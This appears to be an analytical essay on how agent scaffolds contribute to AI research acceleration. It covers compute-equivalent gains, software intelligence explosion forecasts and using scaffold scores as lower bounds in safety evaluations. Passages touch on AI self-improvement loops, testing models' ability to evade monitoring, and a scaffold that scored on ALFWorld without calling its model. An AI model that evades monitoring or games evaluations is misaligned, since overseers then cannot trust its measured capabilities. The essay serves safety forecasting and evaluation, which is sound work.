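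Experiments also need computing power, which a scaffold doesn't provide. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the scaffold speeds up only the researchers' labour by 20%, progress rises by a factor of 1.2^0.55, or about 10.5%, and the extra research shrinks from 0.6 months to about 0.3. The team would get the full 20% only if it also had 20% more computing power for experiments.

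The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. According to an internal index that combines many tests, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR thinks AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

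Cotra estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working:

1. Capabilities depend on algorithms and on the computing power used for training. If better algorithms account for the doubling, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
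3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is about ten times.

The third step matters most for scaffolds. A scaffold that always makes research 20% faster raises the growth rate at first, but this effect fades as ideas get harder to find. Progress stays at a higher rate only if the speed-up keeps growing, and in the carry-over model a scaffold's contribution stops growing unless r reaches 1 or C keeps rising.

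Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. But in a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under 50%.

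None of these estimates separates the scaffolds' contribution from the models'. Anthropic's researchers presumably use both together, so the evidence supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how much of the speed-up they would lose by going back to a minimal scaffold.

### Getting better at building scaffolds

Even if a developer has to discard every scaffold when a new model arrives, it can keep what it learned about making them. Logs, test tasks and the program that runs the search can all stay useful after the model they were made for is replaced. This raises C in the formula. If C grows by 20% per generation, the total gain eventually grows by 20% per generation too, even with a carry-over of zero.

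The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence of this. It did better when each new version could edit the next than when the original agent made all the edits, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents, but the test covered one model and one benchmark. *Evo-Bench* found that stronger models generally wrote more helpful scaffolds, which would also raise C, though that improvement comes from the slow loop.

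How far C can rise depends on how much room for improvement is left. Gundlach and colleagues think the field might soon converge on the best available designs and make little progress after that. There is less evidence for this third effect than for the other two.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters need to compare scaffold gains with gains from training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

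1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

(C here is training compute, not the new scaffold gain in the carry-over model.)

Some estimates of the gains from techniques like tool use rely on published scores rather than new experiments, so they are often only lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took an estimated 20 times as much compute to train, so on those benchmarks the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute.

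Most of the techniques they studied had a compute-equivalent gain above 5. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. LATS, an agent scaffold, had a gain above 10 on a programming benchmark compared with ordinary worked examples, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. The techniques went beyond scaffolds to include fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

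Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals ln(10)/ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years of software progress. This conversion is rough because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a scaffold usually helps with a narrower range of tasks than extra training does.

A compute-equivalent gain is also specific to the model it was measured on. In 2023, chain-of-thought prompting improved performance as much as a ninefold increase in compute, but reasoning models gain little from it. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to be as good as one with ten times the compute, then multiplies by nine for chain-of-thought prompting to get 90. If the tenfold improvement already includes learning to reason step by step, this counts the same gain twice, and the right answer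 is close to 10. Davidson and colleagues said it was unclear how compute-equivalent gains would change with training compute.

### Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

Some theorists think AI could improve itself very quickly without better hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a scenario in which AI systems take over all AI research and find better software, which makes them better researchers, and so on. Their definition of software covers training methods, data, prompts and scaffolds. The two main obstacles they name are limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. An improved scaffold avoids the second obstacle because it works immediately.

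Forethought's note on retraining estimates how much that could matter. It compares a model in which every improvement takes effect immediately with one in which AI systems continually retrain. Forethought considers the first model appropriate for better prompts, better use of tools and agents like AutoGPT. The table gives the number of months until capabilities become infinite in each model, though in reality they would reach a limit before then.

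| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of progress | Without retraining | With retraining, first run takes 100 days | With retraining, first run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. A separate calculation in the same note gives a much smaller delay. If training runs have already become shorter by the time AI does all the research, the pace of progress doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, because one doubling goes towards halving the training time.

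The column without retraining is hard to apply to scaffolds because it assumes that prompts and tools could keep doubling the productivity of the same trained model, with no limit set by its weights. Existing scaffold searches don't support that assumption. They often produce one large gain, by correcting a recurring mistake or adding a missing tool, followed by small ones. The columns with retraining are probably closer to what would happen, with scaffolds adding some speed between training runs. Forethought leaves open the possibility that scaffolds and more efficient ways of running models could together make progress very fast without retraining.

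Counting scaffolds as software also creates a measurement problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many forecasts depend on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. He warns that companies may overestimate efficiency because some algorithms work better with more training compute, which would stay roughly constant during a software intelligence explosion, but he thinks the error is probably small.

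Short-lived scaffolds could distort the same ratio. Suppose better training cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, while research inputs grow fourfold. Each year's scaffold also helps as much as doubling compute, but stops working with the next model. Comparing this year's model with last year's, each with its own scaffold, correctly shows a threefold improvement, so the ratio is ln(3)/ln(4) = 0.79. Leaving out last year's scaffold makes the improvement look sixfold and raises the ratio to ln(6)/ln(4) = 1.29. A ratio above 1 implies an intelligence explosion, so this mistake would lead to a forecast of one instead of slowing progress.

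Forecasters also disagree about how much of recent progress comes from software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half comes from software, including scaffolds, and half from more computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

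His examples point to training rather than scaffolds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, and Kaplan credits the increase to reinforcement learning. The evaluation settings for the index varied, so some of the increase may have other causes.

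These results suggest that there is an improvement loop slower than rewriting a scaffold but faster than training a new model. A developer can improve an existing model through reinforcement learning without repeating its initial training, and the gains go into the weights, where they no longer depend on a scaffold. If scaffold runs can supply the tasks and successful examples for that training, a developer can make a temporary gain permanent without waiting for a completely new model. The speed of this loop may matter more for forecasts of self-improvement than how quickly an AI system can rewrite its scaffold.

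### Test scores as lower bounds

A safety evaluator wants to know the most a model could do, including with scaffolds that nobody has written yet. A score with one scaffold is only a lower bound on that maximum. For example, an evaluator who tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard with only CORE-Agent would have missed the 35.6 points that Claude Code added.

When evaluating a model, it matters little that scaffold gains disappear with the next one. The evaluated model stays the same after its release, so improvements to its scaffold can accumulate for as long as people use it, which could be many years if its weights are public.

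Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60% on some test dangerous, and its newest model scores 45%. If the developer expects better scaffolds to add 10 points while the model is in use, the measures should start at 50%, so it doesn't need them yet for this model. If it expects 20 points, they should start at 40%, so it needs them now.

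Gundlach and colleagues suggest running a model in several scaffolds and using the best result. This brings the lower bound closer to the true maximum, but it also favors scaffolds that scored high by chance. If five scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Running the top-scoring scaffold again on fresh tasks removes most of this error. The result may still be too low, because people may build better scaffolds later.

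A high score doesn't always show what the model can do, either. The scaffold that solved ALFWorld tasks with fixed rules never called its model. An evaluator has to check that the model is solving the tasks before treating a score as a lower bound on its ability.

Limits on training don't remove the need for these tests. Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, so improving the scaffold or doing more reinforcement learning doesn't change it. Anthropic instead proposes testing finished systems for their capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to AI research.

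Scaffolds may also need protection from theft. Gundlach and colleagues note that the code for Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. If a scaffold works well only with the model it was built for, a thief needs that model too. If its gains carry over to other models, the scaffold is a better investment, but a single leak could make many of those models more capable at once.
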